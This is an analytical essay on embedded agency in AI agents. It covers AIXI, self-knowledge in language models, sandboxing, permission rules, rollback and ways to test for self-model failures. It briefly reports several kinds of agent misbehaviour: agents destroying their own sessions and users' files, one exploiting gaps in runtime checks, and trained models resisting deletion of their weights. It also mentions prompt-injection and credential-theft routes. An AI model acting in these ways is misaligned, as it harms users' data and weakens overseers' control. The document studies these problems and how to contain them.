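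$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12 \text{ to } 1$$

The agent now gives the dangerous world a probability of about 11 percent, and expects about a 1 percent risk of death at the next step. If it is in the dangerous world, the risk is still 10 percent.

The agent's calculation is correct, since about 11 percent of agents that start with these odds and survive 20 steps are in the dangerous world. But the only event that could have raised the odds of the dangerous world is the agent's death, "from which the agent can never learn". Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death falls toward zero along the course of action it actually takes, whatever the true risk.

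AIXI can still expect harm from actions it has never tried. In the paper's example, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its experience is equally consistent with the jump being fatal or not, and its initial expectation doesn't change. An agent that administers its own host could similarly stay wary of an unfamiliar command while growing confident about a dangerous one that has happened to work several times.

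### What written reports can add

Suppose an agent trying to speed up a slow server is considering killing a process, X. It has two hypotheses that differ only on whether killing X would end the agent. In truth it would. The agent starts with even odds and has already killed ten other processes without harm. Both hypotheses predicted those results equally well, so the odds are still even. The agent couldn't learn the truth by killing X either, because the only result it could observe is its own survival, which would support the false hypothesis.

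The agent then finds two written reports. One is a line in the operator's manual that identifies X as the agent's runtime. The other is a note by an administrator who saw an earlier agent stop when X stopped. If each report is 20 times likelier to exist when the true hypothesis holds, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{1}\times 1^{10}\times 20\times 20 = \frac{400}{1}$$

This puts the probability that killing X would be fatal at about 99.75 percent. Even if an agent began with odds of 99 to 1 against the truth, the reports would bring it to about 4 to 1 in favor. They would not change the belief of an agent that gave the true hypothesis a probability of zero, because 400 times zero is zero. The calculation treats the reports as independent. If the administrator had copied the manual, the odds would be only 20 to 1.

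Text can supply an outside view of what happens after an agent stops. A persistent agent can also learn about its own interruptions from its logs, if they survive. When something restarts it, it may find that all logged activity stopped immediately after its last command, much as a person learns from others that they fainted.

To learn from what happens to others, an agent must see that it is like them. In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, a reader called cromulented argued that AIXI would not learn about death by watching the destruction of an identical twin. The twin's destruction does not end the survivor's input, so to the survivor it is just a new observation. Another reader, matheist, responded with a stronger case, in which several AIXI-like machines share a room, read one another's inputs and see themselves in mirrors. After enough time, one machine might conclude that it works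 the same way as the others. If an anvil then crushed one machine and its signals turned to garbage, the others might decide to avoid anvils.

A language model that knows how processes work may still not know which process is its own runtime. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that killing its runtime would end it, but it sees 50 unfamiliar processes, each equally likely to be that runtime. It should give only about a 2 percent chance that killing any particular one would be fatal. Reading more about computers in general will not raise that figure much. Checking which process launched its own command line might identify the runtime without any risk.

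General text is therefore least useful on a new host or in an undocumented setup, where nobody has described the setup and the agent may not know what to check. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) reports two trials in which Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Claude Code, tried to stop a script by name and ended its own session. This happened because the command that launched the agent contained its instructions, which included the script's name.

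### What language models know about their own deployment

Pretraining on text gives language models a large advantage over an AIXI that starts from nothing. These models also learn to predict actions along with observations, as does the variant of AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter analyze. Researchers have been testing what models know about themselves since at least 2024. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes one test from that year, the Situational Awareness Dataset, which contains questions for models about themselves, including their training data and where they are deployed.

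Models often lack even basic facts of this kind. *CAPTA* (2026) asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each. Only 8 percent of the 250 answers named the exact model, and 35.6 percent were wrong. The rest were correct but incomplete, giving only the company or model family, for example. All the exact answers came from Gemini-3.7-Flash and MiniMax-M3, which were right every time. A wrong name is usually harmless, and an operator can put the right one in the prompt. But some models repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, so consistency is not a sign of self-knowledge.

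Models' descriptions of their own behavior also tend to be generic. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models said about themselves with what they did. On DiscrimEval, a test of discrimination in decisions, different models' self-reports had an average correlation of 0.74 with each other, while the correlation between a model's report and its own behavior was 0.35. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, the figures were 0.38 and −0.09. Models would show this pattern if they had learned how language models in general behave and applied that description to themselves.

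Training can enable a model to identify a particular fact about itself. *Do You Feel Dizzy?* (2026) studied numerical precision, the number format in which a computer stores and runs a model's weights. An unmodified model identified its own format 11.5 percent of the time, no better than chance. The researchers added a component that they call a nerve and trained two models to use it. On new multiple-choice questions, one then identified its format correctly 99.9 percent of the time and the other 98.9 percent. But the researchers had chosen in advance which fact the models would detect and had built a channel for detecting it.

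## The reply that engineering keeps the agent apart from its host

The second skeptical reply is that engineers can build something close to a Cartesian boundary in software and repair it when it breaks, even if no such boundary exists in nature. For example, an agent that has no power to stop its own runtime does not need to know which process that runtime is. On this view, operators do not have to wait for a solution to naturalized induction, because the agent rarely gets the chance to make the errors that a solution would prevent.

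Brooker (2026), a software engineer, gives a blunt version of the reply: put a strong, deterministic box around the agent, with rules that no faulty prompt, context or memory can bypass. "Deterministic" means that the same request always gets the same answer, whatever the model has read or remembered. Operators can build such a box from six measures, most of which engineers already used on ordinary servers:

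| Measure | How it works | Self-affecting error it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate processes and user accounts | The operating system refuses commands from the agent's account that target the runtime | The agent stops its own runtime while cleaning up a server |
| Supervisor | An independent program watches the runtime and restarts it after a crash | The agent crashes itself, and its unfinished task ends too |
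| Snapshots and rollback | Software saves the state of files and programs and can restore it later | The agent deletes the folder that holds its memory |
| Validated configuration | A program tests new settings before loading them and keeps the last version that worked | The agent saves a setting that prevents its next start |
| Permission lists | The runtime checks each requested action against rules the agent cannot edit | The agent rewrites its own instructions or widens its own access |
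| Versioned memory | The runtime keeps earlier versions of the agent's notes | A wrong guess or a careless summary replaces a correct note |

None of these measures improves the agent's self-model, and none depends on it.

### Moving the runtime out of reach

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, built a boundary of this kind after first trying a design without one. The first design ran each agent in a single container, an isolated environment that held the runtime, the agent's working files and the record of the session. When a container failed, the session was lost. Engineers often could not tell whether the fault lay in the runtime, the network or the container, and they could not easily inspect the container because it often held a customer's data.

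Anthropic then split the agent into three parts. It moved the runtime, which many engineers call a harness, out of the container. A sandbox, or closed-off workspace, runs the model's code, and a log outside both records every event. If the sandbox stops working, the runtime reports a failed tool call to Claude, which can request a new sandbox. If the runtime crashes, a new copy reads the log and continues from the last event.

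The split also gives the agent evidence it would otherwise lack. An agent that wrecks its sandbox keeps running, so it gets an error message and can avoid the same command next time.

The old container was also insecure because the model's code ran beside passwords and access tokens. To steal them, an attacker only had to trick Claude into reading its own environment. Anthropic considered issuing tokens with narrower powers, but that would have meant guessing what Claude could not do with them, and Claude kept getting more capable. Instead, the company moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach.

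Permission lists work on the same principle. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool Claude Code, the tool enforces permission rules and the model does not. Written instructions can change what the model attempts, but not what the tool allows. Users can write rules that block an action in every mode, even the one that skips permission prompts. A settings file inside a project cannot switch on that mode, so an agent cannot bypass the prompts by editing the file. Unless the user has made that mode available in a session, the tool also never automatically approves writes to protected paths, which include its own configuration folder.

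OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies on the operating system for similar limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with no network access and can typically write only to the folder it is working in. A guide on Mintlify lists Codex's own configuration folder as read-only, even inside the working folder. The open-source assistant OpenClaw also has safeguards for its configuration, but they have sometimes failed.

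A separate user account would probably have prevented the accident in which Claude Opus 4.6 ended its own session while trying to stop a script by name. The operating system would have rejected the part of the command that reached the runtime.

Keeping an agent separate from its host is difficult when its job is to administer that host, because the operator has to let it restart services and clear disks. Usually the operator can run the agent on one machine and have it look after another. But a company that gives all its servers to agents must decide who maintains the outermost supervisor. If people do, the separation remains. Two agents could instead maintain each other's hosts, so that neither can damage itself directly. But one might reduce the other's memory to save money, and the other might then misconfigure the first one's server.

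### Undoing what the agent did

Permission lists are applied before an agent acts. Snapshots can help undo a bad action afterward, but they restore only what they cover. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), two popular coding agents undo mistakes by restoring earlier versions of the files but leave running programs as they were. A program may then keep using a setting that no longer exists in any file. DeltaBox saves and restores files and running programs together.

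Changes on other companies' computers are harder to undo. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cleans up a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring the old report would not restore the database, so the two would no longer match. The paper's system takes a snapshot of local files and programs and, for each supported remote change, records an action that would reverse it, such as restoring a row's original values. In tests on system and database administration, this added 1 to 3 percent to completion time. Rollback can also improve performance. An agent that could return to earlier points in a Mario game scored 15 times as much as one that could not. Developers therefore have a reason to build rollback even if they never think about embedded agency.

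Some effects cannot be undone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that once an effect has been released, all such systems depend on what the outside service allows. A database may allow its old values to be restored, but an email can't be taken back once a supplier has read it.

Rollback also creates a new self-model problem. Suppose an agent deletes a folder, and the operator restores the whole machine to its state an hour earlier. The agent's history still correctly records the deletion, so the agent may act as if the folder were gone. Erasing the history would prevent this, but the agent might then repeat the mistake. Guo and colleagues keep the history and add a description of the restored state, along with the results of earlier attempts. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a similar solution that restores the agent's context together with its environment and keeps a separate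 memory of the failed attempt. In both systems, engineers supply the connection between the agent's record and the world that Bensinger wanted an agent to work out for itself.

There is little research on rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works related to agents with lasting state. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 27 offered any form of rollback. The 27 included easy cases, such as reverting a stored fact, as well as hard ones, such as reversing a payment. The count covers published research, so companies may have better tools than it suggests. According to the paper, the gap went unnoticed because an agent that resets after every task meets the rollback requirement automatically.

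### Why text is easier to roll back than weights

Letta, a company that sells memory software for agents, argued in *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025) that an agent's stored text is much safer to change than its weights. People can read a note, compare it with an earlier version, restore that version or delete the note. They can also give the notes to a different model. Weights are opaque, so finding out what an update changed takes systematic testing. Letta concedes that an operator could in theory roll back weights too, but says modern models are too large for anyone to store a copy every time the model learns something. In February 2026 Letta rebuilt its agents' memory on Git, the tool programmers use to track changes in code.

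Size is the weaker half of this argument. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte. A company that updates one shared model every five hours, roughly as Cursor does, would need about 1,750 terabytes a year to keep every version, which a large company could afford. Keeping a separate full copy for each of a million users would take a million terabytes for each round of updates. Operators could reduce this by training and storing only a small set of extra weights for each user.

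Selective repair is a better reason to prefer text to weights. If staff have a 10 percent chance per session of noticing an error, they will take ten sessions on average to find it. Restoring the agent to the moment before the error then discards about ten sessions of good work. If the agent stores what it learns as text, staff can delete the faulty note and keep the rest. They usually can't do this with weights, because further training entangles knowledge with skills, according to *Panini* (Rajesh, Holur and colleagues, 2026). Rajesh and colleagues, who work at a university rather than for a memory vendor, still call learning in weights promising.

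Deleting a note is not always enough, however, because Ding and colleagues point out that a deleted record can survive in summaries the system made from it. If the bookkeeping agent has already turned its note about one supplier into a general rule that foreign suppliers bill in euros, deleting the note will leave the rule in place. The operator needs a record of which notes came from which.

### A model joined to its runtime by a narrow channel

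The measures described so far rest on the assumption that most control over the agent is in ordinary software. Tim Sainburg and Caleb Weinreb examine that assumption in *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*. They call the language model the agent's predictive core because developers first trained it to predict human text. The interface between the model and the runtime carries only text and structured requests.

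Sainburg and Weinreb contrast this separation with the brain, where prediction evolved to improve control of the body. Circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem stabilize posture without the rest of the brain needing a description of it, and the systems that choose actions receive continuous signals about the state of the body. Sainburg and Weinreb use the comparison to show that the separation is a choice, with benefits and drawbacks. They do not conclude that AI agents should resemble brains.

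One benefit is that human text already records the results of successful action. A model trained on a repair manual, for example, can learn which fixes worked without breaking machines to discover them. Another benefit is that engineers can log, test or block whatever passes through the interface. One drawback is that a model that is unsure about a command can express its doubt only in words or tool requests. The words may also mislead, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the computation behind its answer. A model that has learned mainly from records may also describe a procedure fluently but misjudge whether it will work on a particular machine.

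Sainburg and Weinreb describe three designs that place control differently:

- Bounded services, which leave the authority to act with people, allow a capable model to improve safety without acting on its own. But control can leak out through advice. An administrator who runs every command the model suggests has kept the authority in name only.
- Cartesian agents, the usual design today, divide control between model and runtime. Developers can add abilities quickly by adding tools, and they can inspect what passes between the parts. The costs are sensitivity to details of the interface and errors that build up over long tasks.
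- Integrated agents learn to manage their own memory, recovery and stopping from the consequences of their actions. They should therefore depend less on hand-written rules. Besides being harder to audit, they are harder to build, because varied experience of acting is expensive to collect.

The training method does not determine which design an agent has. A model that learned entirely by acting is still part of a Cartesian agent if the runtime controls permissions, memory and stopping.

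### How much small interface changes matter

In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this sensitivity by comparing two ways of requesting the same mouse and keyboard actions on 55 desktop tasks, such as editing documents and spreadsheets. One offers separate functions such as "click" and "drag", while the other puts every action through a single tool and uses a different coordinate system. Moving from the separate functions to the single tool cut Kimi K3's average score from 87.66 to 32.72 percent but raised Qwen3.8 Flash Next's from 28.90 to 81.64 percent.

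Some of the failures were trivial. Qwen3.8 Flash Next, asked to insert a sound file into a presentation, put each coordinate in square brackets when the interface required a plain number. The runtime rejected three attempts without explaining why, and the task ended before the first click. When Zhao and colleagues had the runtime return an explanation, nearly all such formatting errors became recoverable. Ordinary engineering can evidently remove much of this weakness.

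The format of an agent's history is a harder problem to solve. Zhao and colleagues replaced the full record of earlier steps with short descriptions of each action and kept only the current screenshot. All eight models did worse, with average losses between 6.66 and 24.47 points. Runtimes for long tasks often have to shorten old records in a similar way.

Better models may be less sensitive to the software around them. Across the middle 80 percent of the 126 interface designs in the same experiment, GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from about 84 to 94 percent, while Kimi K3's ranged from 33 to 91. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven runtimes and also found that models with higher average scores varied less (a rank correlation of −0.76). The share of tasks finished perfectly was more sensitive than the average score, differing by 9 percentage points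 between runtimes even for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average. The pattern has exceptions. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completed 92.3 percent of tasks in Claude Code and 69.8 percent in Codex, while GLM-5.1 varied by less than one point.

Sainburg and Weinreb say that the pressure to move control into the model will ease if Cartesian agents can work reliably over long periods regardless of the details of the interface. For now, the size of the effects gives operators a practical reason to include tool definitions among the files an agent cannot edit.

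### The pressure to integrate

Sainburg and Weinreb expect control to shift into the model unless someone deliberately resists. Developers increasingly train models on the results of long sequences of tool use. A model trained this way can learn when to retry, when to stop and what to save, which makes the runtime's rules for those things unnecessary. The interface may look unchanged while the model makes more of the decisions. The same training can teach a model to exploit gaps in the runtime's checks, as Composer did with its invalid tool calls.

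Anthropic has already removed one such rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context (the text it can process at once), so engineers made the runtime clear the context periodically. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this habit, so the resets were no longer needed.

Convenience adds to this pressure. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start by default in a mode where a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic says this reduces interruptions but warns that it does not guarantee safety. The second model is separate from the agent, so the boundary remains, but part of it is no longer deterministic in Brooker's sense.

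In *Memory Models: Towards Agents That Learn* (2026), Letta reports that general-purpose models write poor memories, which become vague after repeated editing. It proposes training specialized models to write memories and letting those models change the runtime's tools, permissions and code. Although Letta made the case for readable text, it expects agents eventually to use compressed or newly invented languages that people cannot understand, and sees advantages in also training some memories into the weights. An operator could still restore an old version of such a memory, but could no longer find and delete a false sentence in it.

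Some researchers want integration on principle. *Critique of the Agent Model*, a position paper by Eric Xing and collaborators, argues that a genuine agent must have its goals, self-regulation and learning inside it, and that external software cannot supply them.

### Why separate parts may keep winning

Commercial pressure to sell a complete agent need not push a company to integrate the agent's parts. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes Managed Agents as a service in which customers define the task, tools and limits and Anthropic runs the agent. InfoQ (2026) quotes a developer's complaint that this locks customers into Anthropic's software and format. Yet Anthropic separated the service's runtime, sandbox and log, so its engineers maintain more internal boundaries than before, even though customers see one agent.

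Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the split. The model could start work before a sandbox existed, which cut the median wait for a first response by roughly 60 percent. Customers could connect agents to their own private networks more easily. Being able to replace parts also matters when new models appear every few months. Letta argues that an agent's accumulated memory will become worth more than any one model, which favors keeping the memory in a form the next model can read.

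So far, tight coupling has usually brought modest performance gains or none. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tested two leading models on 53 engineering tasks, each with a plain runtime that works with any model and with its maker's runtime. Each model solved 75.5 percent of the tasks with the plain runtime. With its maker's runtime, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 73.6 percent (in Codex) and Claude Opus 5 solved 69.8 percent (in Claude Code). *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, finds that simple runtimes come close to elaborate ones, although the scores companies report for their own private setups are 2 to 4 percent higher than the best open results. A matched model and runtime can sometimes do much better, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in Claude Code.

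Anthropic dropped the context resets from its runtime because Claude had improved, and it moved the access tokens out of Claude's reach partly because Claude was improving. These decisions suggest that as models get better, the code that limits the damage they can do will last and become more valuable, while code that compensates for their weaknesses will lose its purpose.

Integration would also weaken some protective measures more than others. An operator could still run an integrated agent in a sandbox, block dangerous commands, restart it after a crash and restore it from a snapshot. Integration would weaken versioned memory the most, because an operator usually cannot delete a single mistake from the agent's weights.

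## How to tell an embeddedness failure from an ordinary fault, and what would count as growth

Everyone in this dispute expects agents to make some mistakes about themselves, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it ended its own session. The forecast is that these mistakes will grow into a larger problem. Skeptics who rely on learning expect them to fade as models improve, while skeptics who rely on engineering expect them to become harmless whether or not they fade.

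To settle whether embedded-agency problems grow, we need a way to tell whether a particular failure happened because the agent is part of its world, and an agreed meaning for "grow". Counting incidents is not enough, because all the competing views predict incidents.

### A test for a single failure

Suppose an operator asks an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent's own memory folder disappears. At least five faults could cause this, and only one of them is an error in the agent's self-model.

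| Fault | Invented example | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong self-model | The agent spares every folder that it knows a live agent is using, but takes its own for a leftover from an old installation | A correct belief about which folder it uses |
| Carelessness | The agent deletes the largest folders without looking inside any of them | Checking before deleting |
| Bad objective | The agent knows the folder holds its memory, but its score depends only on the space it frees | A score that counts the loss |
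| Security hole | An outsider has planted a file on the server that tells agents to delete the folder, and the agent obeys | A runtime that keeps untrusted text from giving orders |
| Software bug | The agent asks to delete one old log, and a faulty file tool deletes the whole folder | A corrected tool |

Three questions help to tell them apart:

- Would the agent have made the same mistake about someone else's process or file?
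- Did it know, when asked, that the thing was its own?
- Did the mistake survive a correct description of the setup?

The comparison with other people's files matters because agents damage those so often. OpenAI warns in its safety documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex that simple requests such as "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, an agent trying to delete a file named "~" deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. An agent that makes such mistakes will sometimes damage its own files too, whatever it believes about itself.

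Testers can make the comparison experimentally by running the cleanup task many times with the agent's own folder at risk, and again with the folder of a second, identical agent at risk. Both folders should be labeled equally clearly. If the agent deletes its own folder in 30 of 1,000 runs and the other agent's in 20, the 10 extra deletions, about a third of the self-deletions, need an explanation that involves the self. Testers should also compare what happens afterward. An agent that stops another agent's runtime can notice and restart it, but an agent that stops its own runtime can't, so its errors may do more damage even if they are no more frequent.

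An incident in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) looks like an embeddedness failure but is better explained as an ordinary fault. An agent that had promised to keep someone's secret disabled its own mail server to protect the secret, and failed to realize that its owner would lose the use of the server too. The paper likens this to the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying everything an action changes and everything it leaves alone. But the agent overlooked an effect on its owner, and if it had disabled someone else's server for the same reason, it could have overlooked the people who depended on that one just as easily.

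Asking the agent what it knows is less straightforward than it sounds. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, point out that an agent may be able to state each relevant fact about itself and still never have all of them in front of it when it acts. They express this in a line of logic. Let $\Diamond p$ mean that $p$ holds at some step within a stretch of the agent's activity. Then

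$$\Diamond(p\wedge q)\;\Rightarrow\;\Diamond p\wedge\Diamond q$$

but the reverse does not follow. Let $p$ be "the prompt says where the agent's memory is" and $q$ be "the prompt says never to delete the agent's memory". If the runtime retrieves the location at one step and the rule at the next, the agent would pass a quiz on either fact, yet at no step does it have what it needs to spare the folder. The question itself may also supply a reminder. A better procedure is to restore a copy of the agent from just before the deletion, put the question to the copy, and check separately what text the original had in its prompt.

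Testers can restart the agent from the same snapshot, add one true sentence, "this folder holds your memory", and let it carry on. If the agent no longer deletes the folder, it lacked information. If it still deletes the folder but heeds the equivalent sentence about another agent's folder, that is the strongest evidence of an embeddedness failure this test can produce. A careless agent might ignore both sentences. Neither sentence would affect a bug in the file tool, but testers should be able to find the bug in the logs.

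Some runtimes supply such sentences automatically. *Springdrift* (2026) describes one that computes a summary of the agent's situation from live system data and writes it into every prompt. The summary includes how long the agent has been running, what its subordinate agents are doing and which of its recent tasks failed. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a fuller self-model whose entries come from signed records, the task scheduler and tamper-evident logs, so that no entry relies on the model's output alone. These descriptions can also go wrong. An early version of Springdrift's summary lost its performance counts at every restart. In 28 of the reports Zhong and colleagues studied, the runtime had dropped the user's instructions while shortening a long session.

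If a failure goes away once the agent is told one fact, a skeptic will call it a missing setting. A forecaster will reply that naturalized induction is about working out such facts, and that somebody had to know which fact to tell the agent. Both descriptions fit, because the failure is an error in the agent's self-model that is easy to fix. The open question is whether such errors will stay easy to fix.

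Real failures also often fit more than one row of the table. Zhong and colleagues found that the model contributed to 168 of the 290 cases, the runtime to 218 and the user to 105. These add up to 491, so many cases had more than one cause.

### What counts as the agent itself

The test assumes that people can agree on what belongs to the agent. An earlier position paper, *Position* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025), argues that language-model agents lack the stable identity this would require. The underlying model keeps no record between calls. It may answer the same prompt differently each time, small changes in wording can change its answer substantially, and everything it learns about the world reaches it as text. The paper argues that, as a result, an observer cannot reliably say where such an agent stops and its environment begins, or whether today's agent is the same one as yesterday's.

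Perrier and Bennett argue that adding memory does not settle an agent's identity, because two apparent agents can run on the same model and draw on partly overlapping memories. It is then unclear whether there are two agents or two views of one system. They conclude that the surrounding software can reduce this instability but cannot eliminate it without giving up some of the versatility that makes language models useful.

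The argument is conceptual, and it sets a demanding standard. An ordinary program also loses its working state when it stops, unless something has saved it, yet engineers can usually say which program crashed. Perrier and Bennett would answer that fixed code anchors a conventional program's identity, as law anchors a corporation's. They also grant that how much the instability matters is largely an empirical question. To measure it, Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, define an agent's identity as the set of its attributes that stay nearly constant over a chosen period:

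$$\mathcal{I}=\Big\{a_i \;:\; \max_{r,s\in T} D_i(r,s)\le\epsilon\Big\}$$

Here $a_i$ is one of the agent's attributes, $D_i(r,s)$ measures how far it differs between times $r$ and $s$, $\epsilon$ is the permitted difference and $T$ is the period. Identity under this definition depends on which attributes one lists and the length of the period. For example, an agent that gets a new model every month but keeps its goals for a year is stable in its goals but not in its model.

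Engineers have used different attributes to identify an agent. *Quine* (2026) describes a design that runs each agent as an operating-system process and identifies it by its process number. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) uses a functional definition, under which a resource belongs to the agent's "self-state" if changing it can influence the agent's later decisions, tool use or knowledge. If a supervisor restarts a crashed agent from its saved memory under a new process number, it is a different agent by Quine's standard, even though its self-state is intact. Research on AI welfare has not settled what counts as the agent either. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) reviews recent work that considers the running instance, the persona and the model as rival candidates.

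A model's own answers cannot settle the question, because training can change them. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained copies of five open models on plain statements about what "I" refers to, which contained no preferences or values. Copies that learned "I am my weights" became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete those weights. These models approved their own shutdown 74 percent of the time when an identical copy would keep running elsewhere, but only 18 percent of the time when an unrelated model would take over the work. The untrained models almost never regarded an identical copy as themselves. These were multiple-choice answers to hypothetical situations, and no model had access to its own weights or host. Still, a model's answer to "was that yours?" evidently depends in part on what its developer has trained it to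 call its own.

Testers can avoid most of this trouble by naming the specific effect instead of using the word "self". "Did the agent know that stopping process 4127 would end this session?" has a definite answer under every definition. The comparison with someone else's property is harder to fix. It works well for a process or folder that only one agent uses, less well for a memory that twelve agents share, and hardly at all for weights, since a thousand copies of a model may run on the same weights and updating those weights changes every copy.

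### Three meanings of "grow"

"Embeddedness problems grow" may mean that there are more failures, that each failure does more harm, or that some failures remain after models and runtimes have improved. One of these can increase while another decreases.

The number of failures that cause lasting trouble is a product:

$$\text{unrecovered failures}=N\times e\times u$$

$N$ is the number of self-affecting actions in a month, $e$ is the share of them that are mistakes, and $u$ is the share of mistakes that nothing repairs. Suppose an agent performs 200 self-affecting actions a month and gets 1 percent of them wrong, making 2 mistakes. Its successor performs 10,000 a month and gets 0.1 percent wrong, making 10. If a supervisor repairs 99 percent of the successor's mistakes, about one every ten months goes unrepaired.

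Forecasters could point out that errors rose fivefold even though the agent became ten times as reliable. Skeptics could answer that lasting failures fell from 2 to 0.1 a month, though that comparison gives a supervisor only to the later agent. With the same supervisor, the earlier agent would have had 0.02 lasting failures a month, so lasting failures would also have risen fivefold.

Agents can become more reliable and still cause more failures in total if their use grows fast enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which a monitor flagged severe misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, GPT-6 Astra would exceed the older model's total if it handled more than about 2.15 times as many tasks. Use can grow that fast. Anthropic reports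 that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. The two companies' figures describe different settings, and the flags cover every kind of severe misbehavior, so they don't give a rate for self-affecting errors.

The share of mistakes that are never repaired is the least certain of the three factors. Zhong and colleagues found that 40 percent of the damage was unrecoverable in the reports where they could tell, but people are more likely to publicize serious damage than minor damage. In tests by Chen and colleagues, protected backups restored an agent's files after every corruption, but someone still has to pick a version from before the corruption began. A 99 percent recovery rate for crashes is therefore little evidence that an agent would recover from a false note that has gone unnoticed for months.

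The severity of failures needs to be measured as well as their frequency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues follow safety engineers in multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. If each of the earlier agent's 2 lasting failures a month lost an hour of work, and each of the later agent's lost 200 hours because it administers the company's servers, the monthly loss would rise from 2 hours to 20, even though failures became twenty times rarer. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averages conceal rare catastrophes.

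The most important question for the theory is whether any failures persist despite improvements. In the cleanup experiment, a newer model might delete its own folder in 0.5 percent of runs and the other agent's in 0.1 percent, down from 3 and 2 percent. The excess would have shrunk from 1 percentage point to 0.4, but it would account for four fifths of the self-deletions instead of a third. If it then stayed at 0.4 through several generations of models, even with accurate descriptions of the setup, it would be the residue that the theory forecasts. Zhong and colleagues say that a better model alone cannot solve the problem of dropped instructions, because the text is no longer there to follow. A runtime that kept the text could solve it, so a fault counts as residue only if it persists after both models and runtimes improve.

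### What each side predicts

The forecast is that agents' excess of errors about themselves will persist as models improve, and will grow as agents gain control of their own setup, because an agent that keeps changing its host makes earlier descriptions of that host obsolete. The forecast is also that fewer mistakes will be repaired once agents can alter their own logs, backups and supervisors.

People who trust learning predict that the excess will disappear even if nobody supplies a description, because a capable agent can check which process launched it. They should expect the most trouble on new or undocumented hosts, followed by improvement. They would struggle to explain an excess that was as large after six months on one host as in the first week.

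The engineering reply is compatible with an excess of any size. If it is right, lasting failures will cluster where operators left out a standard precaution and stay rare elsewhere, even with mediocre models. Repeated lasting failures on properly separated hosts would count against it, as would companies generally giving up the separation because it reduced performance too much.

Much of the good news about agents is consistent with all of these views. In a deliberately difficult test of office work, OpenAI found that the rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to zero with GPT-6 Astra, but the test did not compare destructive actions on the agent's own machinery with those on anyone else's. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows an agent what each command changed and lets it undo the damage. Agents caught and reversed hidden harm in 8 of 11 tasks,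 which supports the skeptics' view that agents mainly lack information. But an agent that had stopped its own runtime could not have read the list of changes.

Testing the forecast's claim that the changes compound would be more informative. Testers could run one model in eight setups, covering every combination of persistence, continual learning and infrastructure access. Suppose persistence alone adds 2 lasting failures a month, continual learning 1 and infrastructure access 3. If the changes do not interact, an agent with all three should have about 6 more lasting failures a month than an agent with none. For the forecast to be right, the difference would have to be well above 6.

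## What has been proved about ideal agents that predict themselves

If agents kept making errors about themselves even as models and runtimes improved, the reason could be that learning about oneself is impossible in principle, even with unlimited computing power, or that it is possible in principle but too hard for real machines. Mathematicians can test the first explanation by studying ideal agents with unlimited computing power, and their results mostly count against it. An ideal agent can learn to predict itself if its hypotheses include the world with the agent in it. But the proofs rely on assumptions that exclude much of what the forecast is about.

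### One predictor for actions and observations

AIXI predicts what its environment will send back, but it has no hypotheses about its own actions. The most direct way to make it treat itself as part of the world is to give Solomonoff's predictor the whole history, actions included, as a single sequence. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter mentioned this as an idea to explore. Researchers generally assumed it would fail, but Wyeth could find no solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, so Wyeth and Hutter took up the idea.

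They call the result joint AIXI. After a history $h$ and an action $a_t$, it predicts the next percept $e_t$ with

$$\xi(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\frac{\xi(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\xi(h\,a_t)}$$

Here $\xi$ is Solomonoff's sum over programs, applied to a sequence of alternating actions and percepts. In joint AIXI, both actions and percepts count as evidence for or against a candidate environment, whereas in ordinary AIXI only percepts do. Suppose one program prints histories in which the agent always chooses "left", and another prints histories in which it always chooses "right". When the agent chooses "left", the second program is ruled out, along with its predictions about the environment.

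Joint AIXI predicts a sequence that includes its own actions, but those actions are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses describe, so its hypotheses don't cover that part of the sequence. Wyeth and Hutter could not find useful guarantees about those actions, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks them.

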